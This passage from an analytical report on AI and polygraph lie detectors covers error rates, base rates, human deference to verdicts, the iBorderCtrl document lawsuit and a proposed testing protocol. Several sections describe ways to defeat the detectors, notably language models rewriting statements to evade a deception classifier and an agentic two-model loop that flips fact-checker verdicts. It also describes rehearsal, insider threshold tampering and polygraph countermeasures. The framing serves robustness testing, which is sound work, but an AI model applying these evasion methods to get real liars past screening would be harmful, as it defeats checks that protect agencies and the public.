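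The averages may also be too high. Results such as 10, 60 and 90 percent cannot be shares of 13 answers, so the developers probably left out answers the software could not classify. They also adjusted the thresholds by hand, using data from the same experiment. Gender was one of the 38 inputs, according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, and women made up 7 of the 17 deceptive participants but 3 of the 15 truthful ones. Labelling every woman deceptive and every man truthful would have been correct for 19 of the 32 participants, or 59 percent.

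The test measured accuracy on individual answers, but a guard has to decide about a traveller. If the software misclassifies 24.4 percent of truthful answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions can expect about four of them to count as lies. This happened to the reporter whom The Intercept sent across the Serbian–Hungarian border. She answered every question honestly, but the software classified 4 of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian policeman who read her result said that the system had suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. One case cannot establish an error rate, but six of the nine truthful results in the developers' own test were below 100 percent, so such mistakes were to be expected.

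### What the critics dispute

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik argue that the software probably learned patterns in its training data that do not hold for other people. The developers had 86,586 one-second examples, but examples from the same person closely resemble each other. In each of the nine tests, the software had learned from only 30 people described by 38 measurements. With so few people, a network can find combinations of measurements that separate liars from truth-tellers only by coincidence. This would produce the wide spread of results, from 10 to 100 percent, but so could differences in how people lie.

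They also question the camera's frame rate. Micro-expressions last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, and researchers usually film them at 200 frames per second. ADDS filmed at 30 frames per second, so the shortest micro-expressions would last about one frame. This objection is only partly fair, because O'Shea and colleagues say they measure "microgestures", small movements such as an eye closing halfway, and do not rely on a theory about hidden emotions.

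In *Borderline decisions?*, an analysis in the technology-assessment journal *TATuP*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) start with the theory behind Silent Talker. They trace it to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held a version of the leakage hypothesis described earlier, and show that other psychologists dispute it. Some think that micro-expressions indicate suppressed emotion rather than deceit. But Minkin and Brandner concede that a sufficiently accurate detector could be useful even if its theory was wrong.

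They then propose that a system of this kind is justified only if it is more accurate than human experts. They compare ADDS's accuracy of 74.6 percent with a study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7 percent. The comparison is weak evidence, since ADDS and the officers were tested on different lies and the interval for ADDS runs from 61 to 89 percent. The condition is also too strict, because an adviser who is less accurate than an officer can still improve the officer's decisions if the two make different mistakes. More convincingly, Minkin and Brandner point out that the results of the border trials have never been published. The secrecy of the project's documents later led to a lawsuit.

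The developers respond to such concerns by saying that a person remains in charge. Crockett and colleagues write that the system only advises border guards, "who ultimately have the final say". Whether this makes the errors harmless depends on how many flags the guards receive, how many are correct, and what the guards do with them.

### What a flag is worth when few people lie

Suppose 100,000 travellers use the system and 100 of them lie. Suppose also that the system has a sensitivity of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 25 percent, close to the developers' figures, and that these rates apply to whole travellers rather than single answers.

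| | Liars | Truthful travellers | All | Share who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 24,975 | 25,050 | 0.30% |
| Cleared | 25 | 74,925 | 74,950 | 0.03% |
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.10% |

The positive predictive value is 0.3 percent, so about 1 flagged traveller in 334 is lying. In this example the software flags 75 liars, while a guard who picked the same number of travellers at random would find only 25. But if each second interview took ten minutes, guards would spend 4,175 hours on them, or 56 hours for each liar flagged.

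The share of flagged travellers who are lying depends heavily on the base rate, as Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik show with the developers' exact error rates. If 5 percent of travellers lie, 13.7 percent of those flagged are lying. If 1 in 10,000 lies, the figure is 0.03 percent. About a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for half of all flags to be correct. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many travellers lie at these borders, and any estimate would depend on whether forgetting to declare meat counts the same as giving a false identity. An agency could raise the base rate by interviewing only people already under suspicion because of other evidence, but iBorderCtrl was designed to screen everyone who registered.

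The National Research Council used the same proportion of guilty people, 10 spies among 10,000 employees, when it considered polygraph screening in 2003. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, it concluded that even a polygraph as accurate as its sellers claim would flag too many innocent people to be useful where few are guilty. The council's median AUC of 0.86 corresponds to 78 percent accuracy in the bell-curve model described earlier. At the threshold that gives this accuracy, the test would flag about 8 spies and 2,200 loyal employees. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1 percent of loyal employees would reduce the false alarms to 100 but catch just 2 of the spies.

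A security agency might prefer the stricter threshold because it could investigate 100 employees for months, whereas a border guard has only minutes with a traveller who may never return.

The same problem affects any weak test, including an officer's judgement. If officers questioned all 100,000 travellers and were right 76.7 percent of the time about liars and truth-tellers alike, only 0.33 percent of the people they suspected would be lying. Critics who cite low base rates against the software therefore need another reason to prefer officers. One possible reason is that officers can look for other evidence, such as the contents of a suitcase.

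Using the software and the officers in sequence helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose officers of that quality question the 25,050 flagged travellers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. They would suspect about 58 liars and 5,819 truthful people, so 1 percent of their suspicions would be correct. Opening a suitcase would help much more when the question is whether a traveller is carrying drugs, because it can settle the matter, but it can't show whether someone plans to go home when their visa expires.

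### When a pass becomes evidence of lying

The example so far assumes that nobody tries to fool the software. Now suppose that every liar alters the input and sensitivity falls to 9 percent. This figure is only illustrative, because it comes from the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, which used written stories and a different detector. It is also close to a worst case, because the attacker in that experiment could keep trying with feedback. Truthful travellers change nothing, so the false positive rate stays at 25 percent.

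| After the attack | Liars | Truthful travellers | All | Share who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 24,975 | 24,984 | 0.04% |
| Cleared | 91 | 74,925 | 75,016 | 0.12% |
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.10% |

Flagged travellers are now less likely to be lying than travellers overall, and cleared travellers are slightly more likely to be. Guards would question 25 liars instead of 9 if they chose the same number of people at random. This is true even though the software still flags honest travellers at the same rate as before.

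The reversal follows from a general rule. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of cleared travellers who are lying is

P(lying | cleared) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The rule is easier to see in odds, which are the number of liars for each truthful person. Liars are cleared at the rate 1 − s and truthful people at the rate 1 − f, so

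odds of lying after a pass = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

The last fraction is greater than 1 exactly when the sensitivity s is smaller than the false positive rate f. A pass is then evidence of lying, whatever the base rate. A flag multiplies the odds of lying by s / f, which is then less than 1, so a flag is evidence of honesty. In the example, a pass multiplies the odds of lying by 0.91 / 0.75 = 1.21, and a flag multiplies them by 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

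A pass can never be strong evidence of lying at this threshold. Even if the software caught no liars, a pass would multiply the odds that a traveller is lying by only 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. An agency that discovered the problem would gain little by reversing its rule and questioning the cleared travellers, since it would have to interview 75,016 people to reach 91 liars. The liars could also stop altering their input once they learned of the change.

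The reversal can happen even if some liars don't alter the input. If a share a of liars alters it, overall sensitivity is 0.75 − 0.66a, which falls below 0.25 when a exceeds 0.76. If half of the liars did so, sensitivity would be 42 percent, and a flag would still be evidence of lying, but much weaker evidence.

The agency would have difficulty noticing the attack, which reduces the total number of flags by 66, from 25,050 to 24,984. If the software flags each traveller independently, chance alone makes the total vary by about 137 from one group of 100,000 to the next. Only checks that establish the truth about a sample of cleared travellers would reveal that the liars were being cleared.

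The example also assumes that honest travellers do not alter their input, which may be wrong for written statements. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, the detector flagged only 4 percent of the true stories that Llama had reworded. If honest travellers used the same software with the same result, the false positive rate would be 4 percent, below the 9 percent sensitivity. A pass would again be weak evidence of honesty. Guards would question about 4,000 truthful people instead of 24,975, but would still miss 91 liars. The 4 percent figure may be too low because the experiment excluded borderline stories.

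### What people do with the verdict

The developers' reply assumes that officers can tell good flags from bad ones. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how members of the public, rather than officers, use such advice. They asked people online to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered £2 to those whose lie a later reader believed. They trained a language model on 1,536 of these statements. It classified 67 percent correctly, but flagged nearly half of the true ones as lies.

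Next, 2,040 other people each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 510. The first group had no algorithm, the second automatically saw the algorithm's verdict, and the third could buy the verdict for 5 pence. The fourth group received the same offer, but anyone who accepted learned that the verdict was unavailable and got the money back.

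The counts in the next table follow from the published percentages for the first three groups and for the algorithm alone.

| Who decided | Lies called lies (of 255) | Truths called lies (of 255) | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 40 | 58 | 41% |
| People shown its verdict | 94 | 61 | 61% |
| People who could buy its verdict | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| The algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 63% |

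People given the automatic verdict caught more than twice as many lies as the group without it, with almost no increase in false accusations. Giving people the final say also cut the number of truthful writers accused to 61, from the 120 the algorithm alone would have accused.

But it also more than halved the number of liars caught, from 206 to 94, and people's accusations were no more reliable than the algorithm's. The judges were more cautious than the software but no better at recognising its mistakes. If border guards behaved the same way, giving them the final say would reduce the number of honest travellers under suspicion but would not raise the share of suspected travellers who are lying.

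People followed the algorithm more closely when they had asked for its verdict. When the verdict was "lie", 85 percent of those who had paid to see it made an accusation, compared with 40 percent of those who were shown it automatically. Only about a third of people wanted to buy a verdict. The buyers do not seem to have been more inclined to accuse in general. In the fourth group, people who asked for a verdict and did not get one made accusations only slightly more often than those who had not asked, and chance could explain the difference.

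von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm lets people shift responsibility for an accusation. They also found that people were more likely to request the verdict if they thought the algorithm was better than they were. Minkin and Brandner similarly warn that officers may defer to an automated result because it seems authoritative. A border agency that trained its guards to trust the system might therefore get behaviour closer to the 85 percent than to the 40, although nobody has tested this on guards.

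A "truth" verdict also affected how often people made accusations. People accused 19 percent of writers when they had no algorithm but 13 percent of those the algorithm had cleared, and buyers accused only 3 of 54. Trusting the verdict is reasonable when the algorithm works, but after an attack like the one in the worked example, that trust would make guards less suspicious of the group that contains 91 of the 100 liars.

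Border guards might follow flags more readily than the judges in the experiment did, because sending someone to a second interview feels less serious than calling them a liar. But guards would also find that nearly all flags are wrong. Half of the statements in the experiment were lies, so a flag was correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent in the example of 100,000 travellers. A guard who questioned 20 flagged travellers a day would meet a liar about once every 17 working days, or about once every 139 after the attack, and could easily conclude that flags mean nothing. The policeman who let the reporter through without the suggested checks made the right decision, but he might have done the same with a smuggler.

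Guards could use the flags more selectively if they knew the reason for each one. Crockett and colleagues tried to provide these reasons by replacing the final neural network with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The best tree had 1,072 rules. One classified a moment as deceptive if it met twelve numerical conditions on features such as the direction of the left eye, sideways movement of the face and the degree of blushing. For comparison, a tree they trained on bank-loan applications had 27 rules, and staff could explain a refusal by saying that the customer was new to the bank, had recently started a job and lived in rented housing. The developers acknowledge that even an expert could not say why the deception rules took the form they did. A guard who read one could not judge whether it described lying or the behaviour of a traveller who was tired or looking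 at the wrong part of the screen.

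## Who can exploit an unreliable detector

A guard who cannot judge the reason for a flag also cannot tell whether somebody caused it on purpose. The table lists the people who might want to cause a flag and the access they would need. "Observed" means researchers or reporters have documented the behaviour, and "inferred" means it follows from how the systems work.

| Who | What they want | Access they need | Who is harmed | Evidence |
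|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prepared liar | A pass | Knowledge of the method and time to practise | The agency, and honest people if it tightens its threshold | Observed in experiments on polygraphs and written statements; inferred for automated border interviews |
| An organised group | Passes for many people | A copy of the product, or a way to see its verdicts | The same | Inferred |
| An insider | A pass for an accomplice, or a flag for an enemy | Stored recordings, thresholds or results | The agency, or the person falsely flagged | Inferred |
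| The operator | An admission, a deterrent or a pretext for suspicion | Ordinary use of the detector | The person examined | Pressure and deterrence reported with polygraphs; inferred for automated detectors |

### Prepared liars and unprepared truth-tellers

Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University Rotterdam told MIT Technology Review, "If you know how it works, you can beat it," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Learning how a polygraph works takes little effort. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* describes one trick, which is to hide a drawing pin in a shoe and use it to strengthen the body's reactions to neutral questions. Repeated testing may also teach people how to pass, a question raised in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate between the researchers Aldert Vrij and Don Grubin.

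Truthful people have little reason to study any of this, because they expect the truth to be enough. George Maschke had held a US security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to the FBI. In 1995 a polygraph examiner told him he was being deceptive about classified information and foreign contacts. Maschke told Undark he had answered truthfully. He began reading about polygraphs only after he failed, and later co-founded AntiPolygraph.org. His account doesn't prove the examiner was wrong, but it shows how someone who sees no need to prepare may learn about the method too late.

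Liars who prepare can also cause more truthful people to be flagged. Suppose a detector catches 75 percent of liars and flags 25 percent of truthful people. The liars then learn to lower their scores until the detector catches only half of them. The agency can lower its threshold to catch 75 percent again, but in the bell-curve model described earlier it would then flag 50 percent of truthful people. The detector would catch the same share of liars as before they trained, but twice as many honest people would face a second interview.

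### A group that can rehearse

An organised group has an advantage over a single liar because it can test many people and choose which of them to send. It may be able to buy the detector. According to WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*, Converus, the maker of EyeDetect, claimed close to 500 customers in 40 countries. A sales pitch in TechBuzz News (2025) puts EyeDetect's cost at about a thirtieth of a polygraph's. The researchers behind Silent Talker, the software in iBorderCtrl, also sold it through a company, according to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*. A vendor could refuse suspicious buyers, but a front company that claimed to screen job applicants would look much like the vendor's other customers.

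The group could, for example, rehearse 100 couriers on a detector that flags 75 percent of liars and send only the 25 who pass, without teaching anyone a countermeasure. The next table shows how many of those 25 the border detector would flag, depending on the correlation between a person's scores in rehearsal and at the border. The calculation assumes the same bell-shaped curves as before.

| Correlation between the two scores | Chosen couriers flagged at the border |
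|---|---|
| 0 (a pass was pure luck) | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 1 (the score never changes) | 0% |

Engineers normally want a detector to give the same person the same score each time, but consistent scores also make rehearsal more useful. An agency could weaken the correlation between rehearsal scores and border scores by using a version of the software that nobody else can buy. A group could still send couriers across the border with a harmless lie, such as the wrong hotel, and note who had to stay for a second interview. That would be slower than testing them in an office, and each crossing would reveal only a verdict, not a score.

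### An insider with access to the settings

An employee who can edit a recording, a threshold or a stored result can exploit the detector without knowing anything about lying. In the same model, raising the threshold by one standard deviation for a single liar increases that person's chance of passing from 25 to 63 percent, and lowering it by the same amount for a single honest person increases the chance of being flagged by the same margin. If the employee restores the setting afterwards, the agency's total number of flags will hardly change. Overwriting the result would be even more reliable but easier to discover, because running the recording through the software again would give a different answer.

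Outsiders could gain the same access by breaking in. Amanda McAllister Novak, a privacy lawyer, warned in Military Times' *How AI voicebots threaten the psyche of US service members and spies* (2025) that criminals or foreign-sponsored hackers might take over the Pentagon's AI interviewers and use them to hurt people psychologically. Someone with that much control could presumably alter verdicts too. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* reports that DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, plans cloud storage for its new polygraph project. Storing recordings centrally makes research easier but could let an intruder reach many of them at once.

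### Pressure that does not depend on accuracy

An operator can benefit from a lie detector that does not work, as long as the person being examined thinks it does. In a report described by Federation of American Scientists (2021), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called voice stress analysis "useless". The group remarked sarcastically that a cardboard box covered in foil would cost far less and could still persuade people that a working lie detector was present.

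The bluff has a serious defence, but only for admissions that officers can check. If a courier believes the machine has caught them and tells officers where the drugs are, any drugs the officers find there are real evidence, whatever the machine's accuracy. But a search can't confirm that a traveller intends to overstay a visa. Frightened people also sometimes confess to things they have not done, and Undark says polygraphs may contribute to false confessions and wrongful imprisonment.

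A lie detector mainly puts pressure on people who trust it. A liar who has read about its weaknesses may stay calm throughout the interview, but an honest person who is told that they failed a scientific test may start to doubt their own memory, or admit to something trivial to explain the result.

In 2006 police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of a robbery, and he offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught when he took it. He failed and asked for another, which the police refused. The lieutenant who had tested him told the jury that he had never seen someone show signs of deception and later turn out to be truthful. The jury convicted Mervilus, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years.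 An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

The lieutenant may well have been sincere, because examiners rarely discover their own false alarms. Suppose 100 people fail a test, 20 confess under questioning, and nobody ever establishes the truth about the other 80. The examiner knows of 20 apparent successes and no mistakes, even if most of the 80 were innocent. The operator of an automated lie detector would get the same impression. If developers used the confessions as training labels, they would teach the software to repeat the examiner's errors.

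In Wired UK's *Lie detectors are creeping into UK policing and they still don't work* (2020), Kyri Kotsoglou, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, fears that British police could go from using polygraphs to corroborate other evidence to using them to press suspects for information, which could then help police obtain a search warrant. In the same article, his colleague Marion Oswald objects that most forces follow guidelines and training from the American Polygraph Association, with no independent standard. If a court accepted a warrant obtained this way, the original test result might never be challenged, because the trial would be about whatever the search found.

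Automated lie detectors have already reached police work and hiring. According to Digital Trends, Spanish police have used VeriPol to flag possibly false robbery reports from their wording. A mistaken flag would put a robbery victim under suspicion. WIRED reports that the US State Department paid Converus $25,000 to use EyeDetect in vetting local staff for its embassy in Guatemala, and that Converus's customers mostly use the product to screen job applicants. The Intercept (2023) reports that a member of Converus's own advisory board has doubted EyeDetect's reliability. These cases show that organisations use the software on people with something to lose, but not that anyone has used it to extract an admission.

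An operator who already suspects someone can also repeat the test until the detector flags them. If each test wrongly flags 25 percent of truthful people and the results are independent, 58 percent of truthful people will fail at least one of three tests, and 76 percent at least one of five. The real figures would be lower because the same person usually gets similar results each time. An agency that recorded only the failed test would hide the earlier passes from anyone who reviewed the case.

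The interview itself may do harm. DCSA told Military Times that no volunteer in its trials of an AI interviewer had reported psychological harm. Renée Cummings, a data science professor, pointed out that experiments with a recent prototype had excluded people with mental disorders, whereas real security interviews usually do not exclude them.

### The Pentagon's leak investigations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, US government investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which coordinates military operations and plans. According to *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman, investigators asked whether they had given classified information to journalists, particularly about munitions shortages caused by the war with Iran. These tests were polygraphs, not automated lie detectors, but the Pentagon wants to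 use its new AI-scored system to detect "insider threats".

The Pentagon would not comment on the investigation, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it takes leaks extremely seriously and that protecting classified information is crucial to the safety of US troops. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in July, when he announced a joint task force with the Justice Department, that "leaked information risks lives". Officials gave a more specific reason in CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Very few people had access to the munitions details, and there was concern one of them might be working for a foreign intelligence service.

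People familiar with the leak hunt thought it was meant both to find the source and to deter others from talking to journalists, according to Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt*, which relays the New York Times's reporting. Investigators tested only about 3 percent of the Joint Staff's 1,500 to 2,000 members, but news of the tests could worry the rest.

Two of CBS News's sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaks, but there could still have been a leaker among those tested. If all 50 were truthful, a polygraph at the threshold that gives 78 percent accuracy would have flagged about 11 of them. Zero failures among 50 truthful people implies, with 95 percent confidence, a false positive rate of at most about 6 percent. In the bell-curve model, a leaker would have about an even chance of passing a polygraph that strict. The examiners may have used an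 even stricter standard, or cleared up suspicious readings with further questions.

Oswald sees the department's AI project as a response to the administration's worries about leaks and disloyalty. She told MIT Technology Review that she fears new forms of lie detection will serve more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. She argues that in such cases the tests mainly intimidate people and extract confessions, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). Her claim fits the reported aim of deterrence, but it is an interpretation of the department's motives, and officials have not said they intend to pressure anyone into confessing.

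Kotsoglou calls the project "a misguided effort to reduce the complex to something that is tangible", and thinks that using AI with the polygraph adds uncertainty to a method of doubtful validity. Software may find new patterns in the body's responses, but developers cannot show that those patterns indicate lying without knowing who lied in past tests. To answer this objection, DCSA would need cases where it reliably knows whether the person lied.

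Lawyers who represent clearance holders are divided. Greg Rinckey told Defense News that any more reliable test would be an improvement on today's equipment, but asked what research showed about its accuracy. Mark Zaid was more worried about who interprets the readings. Examiners do this now, but AI would give them a ready-made conclusion. An examiner could then present that conclusion as fact during questioning, which might make the pressure more convincing without making the test more accurate.

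### The fight over iBorderCtrl's documents

A person under pressure can respond better if they know how often the detector is wrong. For iBorderCtrl, that information was the subject of a five-year dispute.

Patrick Breyer, a civil liberties activist who became a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, requested the project's documents in 2018. The European Research Executive Agency, which administered the funding, released one document in full and part of another. It withheld many others to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved. Breyer sued in March 2019.

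The EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour on 15 December 2021. It found that the agency had not fully examined his request for documents about the project's authorisation and had given too little access to those about its implementation, according to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary. The agency had to release general discussions of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection, but could withhold those about iBorderCtrl itself. The project's participants also had to publish a scientific report within four years, according to Biometric Update's *Partial success in transparency lawsuit into EU’s AI lie detector research*. The court considered that this would meet the public's need to know.

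Breyer appealed in February 2022. He accepted that the remaining documents contained commercial information, but argued that the public interest in disclosure outweighed commercial secrecy because taxpayers had paid for the whole project, its scientific basis was in doubt, and the technology could affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. It agreed that public funding can create a real interest in disclosure, but held that this general ground was not enough to override commercial secrecy.

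The Court of Justice nevertheless rejected two parts of the lower court's reasoning. The General Court had said that EU institutions and governments could request information about the results, but they would have to keep it confidential, so the public would still not see it. The General Court had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice replied that having this duty does not show that they fulfilled it. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had offered both points only as additional reasons.

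### Whom secrecy protects

The research agency argued that disclosure would take away the participating companies' competitive advantage and damage their reputations. According to Breyer, it also feared that comments taken out of context could put the companies under pressure before they had finished the technology, and its lawyer told the court that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary" because the project did not yet concern the technology's use. These arguments have some merit, since companies may avoid public projects if they have to reveal their designs to competitors, and early results from a prototype can mislead.

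But the withheld documents covered more than designs. Breyer lists the risks of false positives and false negatives, discrimination, and the stigma a flag might cause. Techdirt's *EU-Funded ‘Automated Deception Detection’ Border Security Project Concludes* makes the same objection about the ethics documents and progress reports. The project admitted in general terms in its FAQ that the system could misjudge people and prejudice guards against them, so publishing the details would have embarrassed the developers more than it helped a competitor copy the software.

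A communications plan described by Breyer also weakens the claim that this was only research. The European Commission released the plan with passages blacked out, which someone later reconstructed. In those passages, the developers acknowledged that using the system at borders would require a new legal basis, and planned to approach members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage legal reform. Lawmakers would have had to decide whether to permit the system without seeing the documents on its risks.

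According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated how many respondents the software classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups. If so, even a complete victory in court would not have revealed an error rate for the border trials, because nobody had measured one.

The fear of helping liars is an argument for secrecy separate from the commercial one, and the rewriting experiments give it some support. GPT-4o succeeded when given the words that mattered most to the detector, but Llama succeeded with only the detector's verdict and confidence. Secrecy about the design therefore hinders a lone traveller more than a group with its own copy of the detector. It also hinders scientists who want to check the evidence and travellers who want to appeal.

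An agency could publish a good deal without showing anyone how to pass. The following division is a suggestion.

| Information | Value to someone trying to evade detection | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, with the number of people tested and results by group | Low: gives the odds but no method | Everyone |
| Test design, including how researchers established who lied | Low | Everyone |
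| Numbers of flags, second interviews and confirmed lies | Low | Everyone |
| Exact features, their weights and the threshold | High | Independent testers bound to confidentiality |
| A person's own recording and the reason for a flag | Moderate | That person and their lawyer |
| A person's exact score | High if they can apply repeatedly | An independent reviewer handling an appeal |

The one real drawback of publishing error rates is that some deterrence would be lost. A smuggler who learned that the detector missed a quarter of liars might take the chance. The loss would be greatest for an agency that used the detector as a bluff, because the bluff depends on people believing that the machine is better than it is. Such an agency would want to keep the error rates secret even if publishing them gave no help to someone preparing to lie.

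## How such a system should be tested before use

An agency must measure a detector's error rates properly before it can publish them honestly. The protocol in the table has four steps, and a detector that fails one should not proceed to the next. Loconte and colleagues call for verifiable ground truth and tests on independent data, and Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating or summarising a statement could reverse the verdict. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) restates principles that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, which are that testers should specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, use attacks designed for the particular defence, and not count secrecy as protection. "Derived" marks criteria that follow from the known failures of lie detectors and not from a published proposal.

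| Step | What testers do | Failure it would catch | Origin of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Validity | Test a fixed version on new people, in the intended setting, with known ground truth | The detector recognises speakers, studios or groups, not lies | Loconte and colleagues; errors by group derived |
| 2. Harmless changes | Repeat the test with other translations, paraphrases, lighting and compression, and with tired people | The verdict depends on the interpreter, the camera or the length of the journey | Pfründer and colleagues for text; the rest derived |
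| 3. Attack | Let people and software try to reverse verdicts, some of them with full knowledge of the defences | The detector works only on people who do not resist | Carlini and colleagues; human attackers from Pfründer and colleagues |
| 4. Officers | Compare officers who use the detector with officers who do not | The software scores well but does not improve decisions | Derived |

### Showing that the detector works

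Loconte and colleagues recommend that developers register their test plan in advance, freeze the trained model and then test it on newly collected data. Freezing stops developers from adjusting a threshold after seeing the results, as iBorderCtrl's developers did by hand. It also means an updated version needs a new test.

The hardest part of testing is knowing for certain who lied, and Loconte and colleagues describe the tension between that certainty and realistic stakes as unresolved. An agency could test the system on both real travellers and actors who give a false story at a checkpoint. It could check the claims of a random sample of the travellers, including some whom the software cleared, against tickets and bookings and with employers.

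The test should use people who are not in the training data, who speak the languages that travellers speak and who answer the questions that officers will ask. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that some verbal cues carry over between topics within a language but not between languages. High accuracy in English is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy in Arabic or Serbian.

The test should also reflect how rarely people lie at the checkpoint. The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues predicts an average accuracy of 83.6 percent when 90 percent of statements have the same label, but giving every statement that label would be 90 percent accurate. Testers should therefore measure sensitivity and the false positive rate separately.

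Testers should report the rates of false alarms and missed lies for each language, sex, age group and skin tone, and for people with disabilities that affect speech or movement. An average can look acceptable even when one group, perhaps speakers of a single language, receives most of the false alarms.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of p. The chance that it flags none of n truthful people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

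(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the statistical "rule of three" comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a system raises no false alarms among 300 truthful people, testers can be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate is below 1 percent. iBorderCtrl's published test had only 15 truthful participants, so even if the software had flagged none of them, the true rate could have been as high as 18 percent at the same confidence level.

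Each false alarm raises the number of people required.

| False alarms in the test | Truthful people needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A test with 299 people would also reject many good detectors. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted maximum, it has a 78 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm and failing. For such a detector to pass about four times in five, an agency needs to test around 1,950 truthful people and allow up to 12 false alarms.

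These numbers refer to people rather than answers, because one nervous person may trigger flags on many answers. If 20 people each answer 16 questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 320 answers carry about as much information as 58 independent ones.

Every group needs its own sample. Showing that the software flags fewer than 1 percent of truthful people in each of ten language groups takes at least 2,990 truthful people in total. If the software flags 30 percent of truthful people in one group and 25 percent in another, a test needs about 1,250 truthful people from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A test needs fewer liars because agencies can accept a less precise figure for sensitivity. About 290 liars are enough to measure a sensitivity near 75 percent to within 5 percentage points.

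### Repeating the test after harmless changes

The second step uses the same statements and recordings with one thing changed. Testers give each statement to two translators, or film each interview with two cameras under different lights, and compare the verdicts. They can also compress a video to the quality the checkpoint's network will deliver. Testers cannot add fatigue to a finished recording, so they would have to randomly assign volunteers to be interviewed before or after a night journey.

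Testers should count how many verdicts reverse in each direction when conditions change, because the overall error rate can stay the same even when many verdicts change. For example, a detector might flag 250 of 1,000 truthful statements, then clear 100 of those and flag 100 others when the translator changes. The false positive rate is still 25 percent, but a fifth of the verdicts have changed. Testers should also score some people twice with nothing deliberately changed, to see how many reversals happen anyway.

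The same rule of three applies to camera changes. To show with 95 percent confidence that a change of camera reverses fewer than 5 percent of verdicts, testers need 59 pairs of recordings with no reversals.

*Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* (2021) describes a similar test of software that sorted tweets into trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation. The researchers replaced a quarter of the characters with lookalikes or a quarter of the words with near-synonyms, partly to imitate misspellings and non-native writing. Models trained only on the original tweets made 33 to 38 percent more errors on the altered ones. The researchers consider resistance to such low-effort changes a necessary first step. They also recommend counting the errors a model makes with more than 90 percent confidence, because people are most likely to trust those.

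### Attacking the detector

An attack success rate means little unless testers also report the conditions under which the attacker worked. The limits below are suggestions, but two research teams have already used a limit of ten attempts.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Feedback | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone applicant | What the agency and vendor publish | None | 1 |
| Repeat applicant | The same | Flag or clear | 10 |
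| Group with its own copy | A working copy of the product | Exact score | 10,000 |
| Independent expert | The design, parameters and defences | Everything | As many as time and money permit |

The result of a robustness test can depend on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) describes a program that tried 26 versions of a sentence before it fooled a propaganda detector. The successful version changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". With a limit of ten attempts, that attack would have failed and the detector would have looked robust. Przybyła and colleagues also found that newer, larger language models were often easier to fool than older ones, so a vendor's upgrade could make a detector less robust.

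The attack in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for testing against repeat applicants. It targeted four systems that check political claims against evidence. One language model rewrote each claim, and a second revised the first one's instructions after each failure. The models received only the system's verdict of true or false, and had ten attempts. A rewrite counted only if it kept the central assertion, stayed close to the original in meaning and read naturally. On the three modern systems, 20 to 40 percent of the attacks succeeded. The attacks cost at most 50 cents per claim.

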